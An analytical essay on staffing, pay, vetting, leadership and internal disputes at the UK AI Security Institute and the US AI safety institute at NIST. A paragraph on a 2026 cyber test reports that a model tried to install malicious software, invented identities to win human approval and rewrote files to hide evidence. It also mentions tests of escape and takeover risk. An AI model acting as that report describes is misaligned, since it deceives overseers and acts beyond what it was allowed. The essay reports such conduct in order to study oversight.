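*strength* = Σⱼ Σₖ *n*ₖ (*m*ₖⱼ − *m*ⱼ)² / Σⱼ Σᵢ (*x*ᵢⱼ − *m*ⱼ)²

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is person *i*'s score on trait *j*, *m*ⱼ is the team's average on that trait, *m*ₖⱼ is the average in subgroup *k*, and *n*ₖ is the number of people in that subgroup. The team's faultline strength is the highest value produced by any division of the team into two subgroups. A value of 1 means that the members of each subgroup have identical scores, so all the differences are between the subgroups.

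Two hypothetical teams each have four members, who may come from an AI company, expect a catastrophe or hold a security clearance. In Team A, two members have all three traits and the other two have none. In Team B, three members each have a different pair of the traits and the fourth has none.

In both teams, two of the four people have each trait, so the average on every trait is 1/2. Each person differs from that average by 1/2, which is 1/4 when squared. The four squared differences add up to 1 for each trait, so the total variation across the three traits is 3.

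If Team A divides into the two 111s and the two 000s, the subgroup averages are 1 and 0 on every trait. The variation between the subgroups is also 1 for each trait and 3 altogether, so the faultline strength is 3/3 = 1.

Team B could instead be divided into the two people from companies (110 and 101) and the two others (011 and 000). The company trait then contributes 1. The other two traits contribute 0, because each pair has one person who expects a catastrophe and one who doesn't, and one person with clearance and one without. The strength is 1/3. Dividing the team by either of the other traits gives the same answer.

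Team B can also be divided into one person and the other three. On each trait, the one person differs from the team average by 1/2, and the average of the other three differs from it by 1/6 in the opposite direction. That gives 1/4 + 3 × 1/36 = 1/3 for each trait, or 1 out of a total of 3 across the three traits. All seven possible divisions of Team B therefore have a strength of 1/3. The strongest division of a team of four can't be weaker than this unless its members are all identical, because the strengths of its three divisions into pairs always add up to 1.

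The two teams are equally diverse if you count only how many people have each trait. But in Team B any two people match on exactly one trait, so everyone has something in common with each colleague. The team could consist of a company engineer who expects a catastrophe, a cleared former company engineer who doesn't expect one, an intelligence analyst who does expect one, and a career official with none of the three traits.

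Reorganising existing staff will not always help. If an institute employs only 111s and 000s, every team that includes both kinds has a faultline strength of 1, whatever its size. To lower the strength, the institute has to recruit people with other combinations of attributes, such as a company recruit who doubts the catastrophe or a career official who fears it. Replacing one 111 in Team A with a 101, and one 000 with a 010, lowers the strength from 1 to 2/3.

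The measure shows how differences line up but not how large they are, which is an important weakness. If everyone in Team A received a clearance, they would differ on two traits instead of three, yet the strength would still be 1. The clearances would help, though, because all four could then read the same documents. The formula also gives each trait equal weight, although a disagreement about catastrophe may divide people more than having worked for different employers does. Outsiders can't calculate the figure for the UK institute without knowing what its staff believe.

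### From ordinary teams to an AI institute

None of this research concerns a government AI safety institution. Of the 95 task-conflict samples in the analysis by de Wit and colleagues, 35 came from laboratories or classrooms, and most of the rest came from ordinary workplaces. Student teams usually break up at the end of a course, and their work rarely puts careers or national secrets at risk.

The research also mostly measures conflict, not difference in worldview. People who share a worldview may still fight over who leads a project, and colleagues who disagree deeply about the future of AI may never quarrel because their work rarely touches on it. The high figures for process and status conflict suggest that an institute could prevent some trouble, whatever its staff believe, by settling who runs each evaluation and who approves the report.

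Performance is also harder to judge in an AI safety institute. A relocation company soon learns whether a delivery was late, and a teacher can mark a student project within days. An institute that warns about a danger may wait years to find out whether it was right, and may never find out if the warning leads a company to fix the fault. Colleagues therefore get less feedback that could help them decide whose judgement to trust.

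Secrecy may also change these predictions. In the categorization-elaboration model, people fail to share information mainly because they lack motivation or ability, or because they are biased. In a national-security team, the law may forbid them to share it. An uncleared researcher can't examine evidence that a cleared colleague isn't allowed to mention, however well the two get on.

Yuan and colleagues found that both task and relationship conflict did less harm in individualistic national cultures, which usually include Britain and the United States. This is only weak reassurance for British and American institutes, because De Wit and colleagues had found no such effect. Yuan and colleagues also found that task conflict did more harm in samples with larger teams, which is a reason to keep project groups small. In the few studies that measured conflict repeatedly, the link between relationship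 conflict and poor performance grew stronger with time. A director should therefore deal with personal friction early, even if many staff plan to stay only a year or two.

An institute that surveyed its own teams would probably have too few of them to learn much. It would need about 970 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.09, and about 100 teams for a correlation of −0.28. The UK institute has only about 100 technical staff.

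## How did the UK bring researchers, civil servants and intelligence staff into one institute?

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce that preceded the UK institute in June 2023. The department in charge of AI policy then employed one AI researcher. Hogarth wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. It now has over 100 technical staff. The founders had almost no existing team, so they could design pay, vetting and the chain of command around the people they wanted to hire.

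### The founders' design

The government had a practical reason to employ researchers and security staff together. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that companies' own safety research had no common standard of quality, and that only governments could run national-security evaluations because these require "very sensitive knowledge". A machine-learning researcher can measure how well a model answers questions about pathogens, but may need someone who has studied real weapons programmes to say which answers matter. According to research on mixed teams, varied knowledge should help most on this kind of task.

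The taskforce followed the model of Britain's COVID-19 vaccine unit, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), and some of its officials had worked in crisis teams. Oliver Ilott, the institute's director in 2024, had set up the government's COVID strategy team, run the prime minister's private office and negotiated over Brexit, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Ollie Ilott*. Nate Burnikell, the taskforce's head of safety, had worked on the response to COVID-19 and on a scheme to house Ukrainian refugees, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. This experience had probably made them more used to taking outsiders' advice at short notice than most officials were.

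Hogarth also recruited an external advisory board with both scientists and security officials on it. Its members in 2024 included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist; Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; and Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser. Hogarth did not say how often the board met or whether the director had to follow its advice, so its effect on daily work is unclear.

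Bengio also chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, with contributors from 30 countries, and the institute's staff ran the report's secretariat. Part of the report's purpose was to point out where scientists disagreed, so the staff who worked on it had some practice in recording disagreements without having to settle them.

The prime minister's office has always backed the institute, and much of that backing has come through individuals. Ilott had run the private office. Jade Leung was the prime minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer at the same time. The current director, Henry de Zoete, was the prime minister's AI adviser until July 2024 and led the work to set up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. These ties gave researchers a short route to the prime minister, but they can lose it when one person leaves.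 Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026, for personal reasons according to the Cabinet Office.

In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, as the government announced in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The institute's website still names the old department. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that redistributing the department's responsibilities would increase uncertainty and reduce focus. The institute is now closer to the prime minister, but so is his new AI Taskforce, which has to find ways for AI to increase growth and improve public services.

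### Pay, nationality and vetting

The AI Security Institute pays its technical staff a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance". According to its *Expression of Interest*, a job advertisement for researchers, most offers are between £65,000 and £145,000. The job is outside the pay framework the civil service normally uses for digital specialists. At the lowest level listed, the base is £39,850 and the allowance adds at least £25,150. At the highest, the base is £74,605 and the allowance adds £70,395, almost half the total.

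The two highest levels have the same base salary, so the institute can pay a researcher £10,000 to £20,000 more by raising only the allowance. It also saves on pensions, because it contributes 28.97% of the base and nothing on the allowance. For someone earning £145,000, its pension contribution is about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if the whole salary counted.

A policy official on the highest base salary without an allowance would earn about half as much as a research colleague. The institute does not list policy salaries in the same advertisement, so the real gap may be different. Such a gap could cause resentment, particularly if the official has to explain the researcher's work to ministers, but none of the published staff accounts mentions it.

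At the exchange rate in the New York Times profile of the institute, £145,000 is about $195,000, almost exactly the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, which limits what CAISI can offer. A higher pay ceiling therefore doesn't explain why the British institute is so much larger. It has more money to create posts, and its pay compares better with other public jobs in Britain than a similar salary does with public jobs in the United States.

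Nationality rules also differ between jobs. The AI Security Institute says on its careers page that it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Applicants for other roles must meet the civil service's rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or indefinite leave to remain in Britain. This lets the institute recruit researchers worldwide while keeping the normal rules for people who advise ministers or run operations.

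Vetting depends on the post, and some posts require only basic checks. A Counter Terrorism Check or Security Clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and Developed Vetting, the most demanding level, usually requires at least ten. A researcher who moved to London from abroad for a two-year post might therefore qualify for Security Clearance only as the job was ending, and would have no realistic chance of Developed Vetting.

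The institute accepts researchers of any nationality, but its job advertisement states a "strong preference" for people who could pass a Counter Terrorism Check. In practice, this favours applicants who already live in Britain.

These arrangements solve a recruitment problem, but they may strengthen a faultline. A foreign researcher from an AI company is likely to have a technical job, a large allowance and no high-level clearance, while a long-serving security official is likely to have a non-technical job, little or no allowance and high-level clearance. A disagreement between them about a test would add to these existing differences.

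### The leadership

The institute has appointed leaders from different professions. The table compares the posts in its published accounts from 2024 with its current list of leaders.

| Post | 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Ian Hogarth, technology investor | Ian Hogarth |
| Vice-chair | None listed | Jade Leung |
| Director | Oliver Ilott, career official | Henry de Zoete, entrepreneur and former government adviser |
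| Chief strategy officer | None listed | Nate Burnikell, career official |
| Chief technology officer | Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI | None listed |
| Research leaders | Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind; Chris Summerfield, Oxford; Yarin Gal, university professor | Chris Summerfield; Pawan Mudigonda, formerly of Google DeepMind |

Adam Beaumont served as interim director between Ilott and de Zoete. He had previously been GCHQ's chief AI officer, led an AI research laboratory and handled the response to major terrorist incidents, according to his official biography, *Adam Beaumont*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that he returned to GCHQ in August 2026.

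One of these three directors came from the civil service, one from the intelligence community and one from business and politics. None built his reputation as a machine-learning researcher. Scientists have led much of the research, while someone who knew how to get things done in government ran the organisation. This division may have prevented some arguments about who was in charge, which the studies of team conflict found more harmful than arguments about the work itself.

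The division was never complete. Burnikell entered government through an internship scheme for students from poorer backgrounds and then joined the civil service's graduate programme. He later became deputy director of the research unit, where he set research strategy and led the technical teams. The scientists presumably had to accept a career official's judgement on priorities, but no published account describes how they felt about it.

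### From a test to a decision

Security specialists take part in evaluations from early on. TIME describes teams of AI researchers and national-security officials testing whether models could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or escape their makers' control. Threat specialists also carry out the red-teaming, so they help produce the evidence.

Secrecy could easily have kept researchers, civil servants and intelligence staff from working together. The institute tests models on computers that belong to AI companies, so anything its staff type might leave government control. Its testers therefore use harmless substitutes for classified information. Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed laboratory advice about a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

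This method may also help people with different clearances to work together. A cleared biologist can choose a harmless procedure that requires the same skills as a dangerous one, and an uncleared engineer can then run the test and analyse the answers without knowing which weapon the biologist had in mind. This is an inference from the method, as nobody at the institute has publicly described the division of labour this way.

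Substitutes can show whether a model has a skill, but not whether it would refuse a dangerous request, because a good safeguard should let harmless questions through. The institute therefore has to test safeguards separately, as its red team does when it tries to obtain forbidden answers. The engineer must also trust the biologist's judgment that the substitute is fair, because the engineer can't check it against secret material.

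Staff send the results to the developer and to certain government agencies, and publish some of them. The evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 is the best documented recent case. On 28 April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters that the evaluation had made other countries eager to learn from the institute (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). In June, when members of the House of Lords asked about national security, a minister cited the institute's early access to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

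Ministers were also acting on the same danger. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter of 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that once required rare expertise. The timing fits with the institute's evaluation of Mythos, but isn't proof that the evaluation prompted the letter.

Much less is known about what the institute does between running a test and publishing the results. Neither Ilott and Leung nor the reporters from TIME and the New York Times explain who approves a finding, who decides to keep it secret, or what happens when a researcher and a security specialist disagree about it. Different worldviews would matter most in these decisions and disagreements.

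### What staff have said

Irving has given the fullest first-hand account, in *Why I joined AISI*. Before joining in April 2024, he had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He explains that safety research was progressing slowly compared with AI itself, and that very few senior researchers were doing technical work connected to policy. He had also felt uneasy at the companies, because safety work there can speed up AI development as well as make it safer. Nearly everyone he consulted thought the institute was the better choice.

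His account of the interview process shows how much freedom a senior recruit could have. He asked what he would work on, since the institute already had people running evaluations. Someone replied, "What do you think?", and he wrote a long list of topics on a whiteboard. He then spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and on the risk of losing control of AI in particular.

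He also advised colleagues on evaluations and diplomacy, and travelled to the Seoul summit with the British delegation. So although he was interested in future systems, he still worked with people focused on present threats or on policy. He enjoyed working with diplomats and lawyers, and reports "a sense of common goals throughout", with disagreement only about strategy and details.

That last remark is the most direct published evidence on the question of worldviews, but Irving made it in recruitment material that ends by asking readers to apply for jobs. The institute's careers page also carries his praise for its mix of technical, policy and civil-service staff, and an endorsement from Gal. The page now lists both men as former employees. People can mean what they write in such material, but they have little reason to mention a bad argument with a colleague.

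The New York Times profile is independent journalism and is less flattering in places. It reports that recruitment is difficult and that many employees turned down multimillion-dollar pay at AI companies. But the four institute figures it quotes, Davies, Leung, Beaumont and Hogarth, all led a team or the organisation. TIME quotes Leung, Irving and Hogarth by name, and its unnamed sources talk more about the companies than about relations between colleagues. A junior policy adviser or an analyst on loan from an intelligence agency might have described the institute differently.

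The Financial Times reported more serious problems in September 2026. According to Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian summary of the article, several employees had taken sick leave because of stress. Tight deadlines for testing unreleased models and fear about the speed of progress had damaged morale. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary, adds that four further sources described the effect of the deadlines, and that specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry were especially worried by the latest jump in AI capabilities.

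One anonymous former employee told the newspaper that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can produce a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture and style of management. This is one person's view, and the article also covers staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But the research on diverse teams emphasises a different danger. Here the trouble came from a conviction that colleagues shared, which may have made it harder for anyone to ask for a slower schedule.

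### How well has it worked?

The institute does well on the first of the four tests, sound findings, at least in the work it publishes. *Science* published the institute's large-scale study of how chatbots change people's political opinions. The institute has also released Inspect, its evaluation software, for free, so outside researchers can use the same tools and look for mistakes. Security experts widely cited its Mythos findings.

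Some of the AI Security Institute's research also helps with questions that a minister might ask. In one recent study, the institute compared the hacking skills of closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If a government learns that a closed model has a dangerous skill, it can use the gap to estimate how long it has before the skill is freely available.

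An incident in the summer of 2026 is harder to judge. The institute reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had shown "novel and potentially deceptive" behaviour in its cyber tests, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026). In what seems to be the same incident, Mythos tried to install malicious software, invented identities to get people to approve its actions and rewrote files to hide the evidence. Researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. The finding was valuable and the institute deserves credit for disclosing it, but an hour is a long time for a test to run in a way its designers had not approved.

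Outsiders can't assess the confidential work in the same way. Irving also warned in TIME that the science of evaluations was too weak to rule out every risk, and that some of the necessary experiments could only happen inside the companies. The institute's successes therefore show that a mixed staff can find real dangers, but they don't show how many it misses.

There is good evidence that ministers use the institute's findings, but the evidence for everyone else is mixed. Companies do respond to the red team, according to Davies, but the institute often doesn't disclose whether they have acted on a particular result. In November 2026, Burnham quoted the institute's warning about losing control of AI from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Loss of control is the danger that people outside the field most often associate with safety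 researchers, but an entrepreneur and a career official signed this letter, which suggests that the concern had spread well beyond the researchers.

Parliament has had more trouble getting the institute's attention. In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked for a meeting as part of an inquiry into AI and work. *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), a letter of 7 September from the committee's chair to de Zoete, complained that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months and that the institute had then offered a date during a parliamentary recess. The delay overlapped with a new director and a new department, so it may have been ordinary confusion, but it is still a poor result for a body that justifies itself as publicly accountable.

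Retention is mixed too. The technical staff has more than tripled since May 2024, but of the four people Hogarth named then as leading the research and technical work, only Summerfield still has a research post. Irving and Gal have left, and Leung is now vice-chair. Antony Declercq, who led the government's work on designing institutions to regulate AI security, has moved to RAND. The known departures include researchers, a policy official and an intelligence officer who returned to his old employer, so they don't suggest that one group drove out another. But they are too few and too senior to represent the whole staff. The reports of sick leave are more worrying because they involve several people at once and point to a cause that managers could address.

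The fourth test, whether staff can object safely, has the least evidence. Irving describes open discussion, and the former employee describes a culture that could become toxic. Both may be right about different teams or years. A staff survey that reported answers separately for researchers, officials and security staff would be much better evidence than either account, particularly if it included a question on whether people had ever kept quiet about a finding they thought was wrong.

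### Structure, money, timing and conviction

The institute's design removed several obstacles that would have stopped the groups from working together. Many researchers could not have afforded the job, or would have refused it, without the allowance. The institute would have lost many foreign candidates without separate nationality rules, and fewer researchers could have worked on biological and chemical threats without harmless substitutes. Another government could copy these arrangements.

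The institute's large budget made this design possible. TIME put its initial £100 million at around ten times the budget of its American counterpart. That was enough to hire some people to study loss of control and others to study hacking or persuasion. A smaller institute would have had to choose between these topics, and colleagues have less reason to fight when they can all pursue their own priorities. The British experience is therefore weak evidence of how the same people would behave if the budget fell sharply.

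The founders were also lucky with their timing. In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in Downing Street. He asked why they had signed a statement comparing the risk from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war, and persuaded them to give his government early access to their models. The institute began with a supportive prime minister, cooperative companies and almost no competition from other governments for recruits, a combination few public bodies have.

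Shared conviction is probably the most important of the other explanations, and the hardest to separate from the institute's design. People who gave up far higher pay to join probably already cared strongly about the dangers of advanced AI. The institute openly selects for this by asking for "mission-first" people on its careers page. It also focused from the start on the gravest risks, and since 2025 its remit has been narrower and more focused on security. Someone who thought that discrimination was the urgent problem, or that warnings about advanced AI were mostly hype, would have had less reason to apply.

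The staff may therefore differ more in profession than in worldview. Ilott and Leung wrote that people who worry about a danger should measure it, which offers a way to handle the remaining differences. Sceptics and pessimists can both accept that rule, and the officials and intelligence staff, not all of whom came through the AI safety community, seem to have worked productively under it. Measurement is less helpful for deciding which danger should get more funding, but the institute has had enough money and agreement to avoid the hardest disputes over that.

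Conviction can't be the whole explanation, because the institute has continued to produce useful work under three prime ministers and after several of its best-known researchers left. The rules on pay and recruitment let it replace them. But Hogarth has been chair throughout, and de Zoete helped found the institute he now directs, so it is not yet clear how it would work without its founders.

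## What did the dispute over Paul Christiano's appointment in the United States show?

Unlike the UK institute, whose founders started with almost no staff, the American institute started inside NIST, which dates from 1901 and has its own scientists and ideas about evidence. In March 2024 anonymous sources claimed that some of those scientists were threatening to resign because the government was about to appoint Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. The claim became a standard example of a conflict over worldviews in a government AI safety institution, although much of the story depends on two people whose names and employers are unknown.

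### NIST's measurement culture

NIST counts measurement science, "rigorous traceability" and standards among its core competencies. Traceability means that an unbroken series of comparisons connects a measurement to an agreed reference. For example, a laboratory checks its scales against a set of weights, a calibration service checks those weights against more accurate ones, and the series ends at a national standard. Two laboratories that weigh the same sample should then get the same answer, whatever their staff believe.

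Evaluations of frontier models had nothing like this in 2023. If two competent teams asked a chatbot different questions about pathogens, prompted it differently and set different pass marks, there was no agreed reference to show which team was right. A NIST scientist could therefore have doubts about the new institute's work without an opinion on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

Members of Congress raised this problem before the dispute over Christiano. On 14 December 2023, three Democratic and three Republican leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). They praised NIST's work on trustworthy AI but worried that the institute might fund outside organisations whose research would not be transparent (Nextgov,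 *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding*, 2023). They also saw "significant disagreement" among AI experts about how to work on safety problems, or even how to define and measure them, according to a Wired report that AIPressRoom reposted.

The lawmakers were referring to a grant to RAND, a research organisation with which NIST was considering a partnership. RAND received money from Open Philanthropy, which funds work on catastrophic risks from AI. In *Politico*'s report, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, an anonymous AI policy specialist questioned how RAND could take money from both Open Philanthropy and the government for the same purpose. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process for research partnerships. On 19 December it also asked outside experts and companies for advice on standards for evaluations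 and red-teaming, though it is unclear whether the letter prompted this.

People can evidently support a safety institute while doubting the science it depends on. The lawmakers were not trying to stop the institute. Two of them, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, led a request in February 2024 for an extra $10 million to establish it, and a third, Zoe Lofgren, joined them, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024). Obernolte later sponsored the bill that would write CAISI into law.

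### The appointment and the alleged revolt

Christiano has a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley. From 2017 to 2021 he led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make future AI systems act in line with human interests. He also started the testing project that is now part of METR.

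He also had a reputation as a pessimist. On a podcast in 2023 he spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom", according to SiliconANGLE (2024), and some people called him a "doomer". But he did not think advanced AI was about to arrive. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview recorded before the appointment, Patel called Christiano's timelines "relatively modest", with a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that Christiano's expected appointment had caused a crisis within NIST. It linked him to effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good, and to its offshoot longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's long-term future. It also cited the common complaint that worry about extinction distracts from risks people can already measure.

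At least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation" told VentureBeat that staff members and scientists had threatened to resign. The employees allegedly feared that Christiano's association with the two movements would compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity. One source said that officials had rushed him through the hiring process without anyone knowing until that day. The order to appoint him reportedly came directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, although the post was not political.

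Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, defended the choice in the same article. President Biden's executive order on AI had asked NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and Kaushik thought Christiano "extremely qualified" for this. Christiano trained in computer science, so he was presumably qualified to test the models, and the institute would still have needed weapons specialists from elsewhere. Kaushik also wrote on X that a quick hire should be celebrated because the order's deadlines required the institute to move quickly.

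Kaushik also understood the scientists' apprehension. He said NIST had always done "methodical measurement research that is highly grounded" and was now trying to evaluate hypothetical risks. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider an appointment if it did cause some of NIST's best scientists to quit.

### How strong is the evidence of a revolt?

VentureBeat did not say how many people had threatened to resign or what jobs they held. NIST has more than 3,000 employees, and the two sources might have been describing dozens of them or only themselves. VentureBeat also did not say whether either source worked at NIST. The reporter might have left that out to protect an employee, or because the sources had heard the story second-hand.

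No letter, petition or named objector supported the claim that NIST scientists had threatened to quit. Kaushik himself mentioned it only conditionally, writing "if there's truth to NIST scientists threatening to quit", as Ars Technica reported in April. Its reporter looked for public statements from NIST staff considering leaving and found none. The Commerce Department does not comment on its staffing, so someone may have left quietly.

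Later coverage made the dispute sound bigger than the evidence justified. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quoted a more cautious passage from Ars Technica, which described "rumors" and called VentureBeat's report "controversial". The headline was also wrong about the job, because Elizabeth Kelly was already running the institute.

It is reasonable to believe that some people at or near NIST were unhappy, but the public evidence is too weak to support the much larger claim that there was a revolt.

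### The leadership team

Raimondo confirmed the appointment in April 2024, when she added five people to the two leaders she had named in February. The table is based on the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, but Kelly's background comes from TIME and Elham Tabassi's from Brookings' *Elham Tabassi*.

| Post | Person | Earlier work |
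|---|---|---|
| Director | Elizabeth Kelly | Economic policy adviser to President Biden |
| Chief technology officer | Elham Tabassi | Led AI research, evaluations and standards work as a career civil servant at NIST |
| Head of AI safety | Paul Christiano | Alignment research at OpenAI and the Alignment Research Center |
| Chief vision officer | Adam Russell | Social anthropologist who managed defence and intelligence research programmes |
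| Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Mara Quintero Campbell | Lawyer who managed operations for 300 staff at another Commerce Department agency |
| Senior adviser | Rob Reich | Political scientist at Stanford who writes about ethics and technology |
| Head of international engagement | Mark Latonero | White House AI official and former consultant to the UN's human rights office |

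Christiano was one of seven leaders, and the others had very different backgrounds. He was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for capabilities that matter to national security, and to advise on reducing the risks. Reich was to bring in the views of civil society organisations, which often care more about rights and present harms. Tabassi came from the measurement tradition that Christiano's critics supposedly wanted to protect.

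This brought several outlooks into the institute, but Christiano was in charge of its most important work. The department did not explain who would have the final say if he and Tabassi disagreed about a test. If each leader kept to a separate area, the result might have been the "compartmentalized coexistence" that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against. The mixture of outlooks can't have been only a response to VentureBeat's report, since Raimondo had appointed Kelly and Tabassi a month earlier.

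### What happened afterwards

Under Kelly, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). She left in February 2025 and is now head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic (Concordia, *Elizabeth Kelly*). After more than 25 years in the civil service, Tabassi moved to the Brookings Institution, a think tank, to direct its work on AI and emerging technology. Brookings (2025) announced the move on 30 January. Both departures came within weeks of President Trump's inauguration and at least ten months after VentureBeat's report, so the change of government is a likelier reason for them than Christiano's appointment.

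Christiano stayed on despite the dispute, serving as head of safety from 2024 to 2026, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026), and remaining an adviser even after Collin Burns lost the director's job within days of getting it in April 2026. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. CAISI did not say how many took place under each president or which ones Christiano worked on. The total is evidence that the institute could produce work with him in a senior post, but it is little evidence of that work's quality.

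His main job is now at the Alignment Research Center. In September 2026 he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation says he is still a senior technical adviser at the government institute but will take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations. A possible conflict of interest has thus led him to give up the testing he was appointed to run. VentureBeat did not report that concern among the objections to his appointment, which allegedly caused a revolt.

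### Worldviews, evidence or procedure?

VentureBeat's sources pointed most directly to a clash of worldviews, saying that staff objected to effective altruism and longtermism. But staff allegedly feared for the institute's objectivity, and someone who shared Christiano's worries about AI could also have feared that his connections would bias it. Nobody reported an objection to a particular test he wanted to run. VentureBeat had also recently published articles about the spread of effective altruists in AI policy, so it may have been more likely to hear from the movement's critics or to describe the complaint as one about effective altruism.

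NIST's standards of evidence are a better-documented source of tension. Six members of Congress and Kaushik described the problem under their own names, and the lawmakers did so three months before VentureBeat's report. None of them worked at NIST, so their statements make it plausible that a measurement scientist would object but don't show that one did.

Christiano's statements suggest that this disagreement was smaller than his reputation implied. In the lectures that Wiblin published in November 2026, Christiano said there was a high risk that AI systems would take over within three years. He acknowledged that there was no quantitative model or set of comparable cases to supply a number, and that any figure was a subjective opinion. His own estimate was "something like a coin flip" if people developed AI as fast as they could. A NIST scientist could agree with his caveats and still refuse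 to base policy on the figure.

His government job did not require anyone to accept the figure either. A team can test whether a model can find a security flaw or help with a dangerous procedure, and colleagues can argue about the test without first agreeing on the chance of a takeover. Agreeing on which tests to run first would have been harder.

Anger at the hiring procedure is plausible, but only one anonymous source described the rush. If the account is right, staff at a scientific agency had good reason to resent a secret, hurried appointment ordered by a politician, whoever got the job. Research on team conflict also links disputes about who does what, and how, to poor performance more strongly than disputes about the content of the work. The deadlines Kaushik pointed to explain the hurry but not the secrecy. The department could have dealt with much of this complaint by publishing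 the criteria for the job and the reasons for its choice.

The dispute doesn't show how much staff objected to the procedure and how much to Christiano's worldview, because nobody knows how the same staff would have reacted if he had won an open competition, or if Raimondo had rushed in a physicist with no connection to effective altruism. The complaint about RAND had also combined a lack of competition with links to the same movement, so the two causes probably strengthened each other. Someone who already suspected effective altruists of having special access to government would have taken a hurried appointment as proof.

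On the public record, the tension over evidence is the best supported of the three, the complaint about procedure is plausible, and a revolt over worldviews is unproven. Even if VentureBeat's sources were entirely right, they described how people reacted to Christiano's reputation before he started work. Nobody has reported whether the objectors later worked with him or changed their minds.

The people who worked with him were probably a different group. Fortune (2025) reported that most of the institute's staff were still on probation in February 2025, which suggests that many joined after the dispute. They would have known that he led the testing when they accepted the job, and scientists who strongly objected to him could have stayed elsewhere in NIST.

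## What changes when national security becomes the main purpose?

The American institute's evaluations are unclassified, so scientists at NIST who doubted Christiano's approach could at least have asked to see his results. But when national security becomes an institution's main purpose, some staff lose the right to see what their colleagues have found. Between late 2024 and early 2025, the American and British institutes both moved closer to their countries' defence and intelligence bodies. The British government also pressed the Alan Turing Institute, a publicly funded research charity, to turn to defence, and many of its staff were furious.

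### How secrecy changes joint work

Staff at these institutes have published almost nothing about how security clearances affect their teams, so outsiders have to infer the effects from the rules on classified material and from research on teams.

In a hypothetical case, two colleagues both think there is a 10% chance that a hostile group could use a new model to make a weapon. Both consider a missed danger four times as bad as a false alarm, so they should warn if the chance is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. At first, neither wants to warn. Then one of them, who has a clearance, reads a classified intelligence report that is five times as likely to exist if the danger is real than if it isn't. This raises her odds from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of about 36%, and she now wants to warn. Her colleague hasn't seen the report, so he still thinks the chance is 10% and doesn't want to. They have the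 same values and started from the same facts, but she can't tell him why they now disagree because the report is classified.

If he knows that she started with an estimate of 10% and would warn only above 20%, he can conclude from her advice that she has seen something important. But if he thinks security specialists will warn about anything with a 5% chance, he learns nothing, because he would expect the same advice without any report. Secrecy therefore probably does more damage in a team with different worldviews than in one whose members know how their colleagues think.

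British testers avoid this problem during a test by using harmless substitutes for classified information. The substitutes help less before the test, when someone has to choose which danger to test for, and afterwards, when someone has to decide whom to tell.

Foreign researchers are the most likely to lack access to secret material, because residence requirements keep recent arrivals from getting the higher clearances. If more of the work becomes secret, these researchers could keep their jobs but lose access to some of the most important projects.

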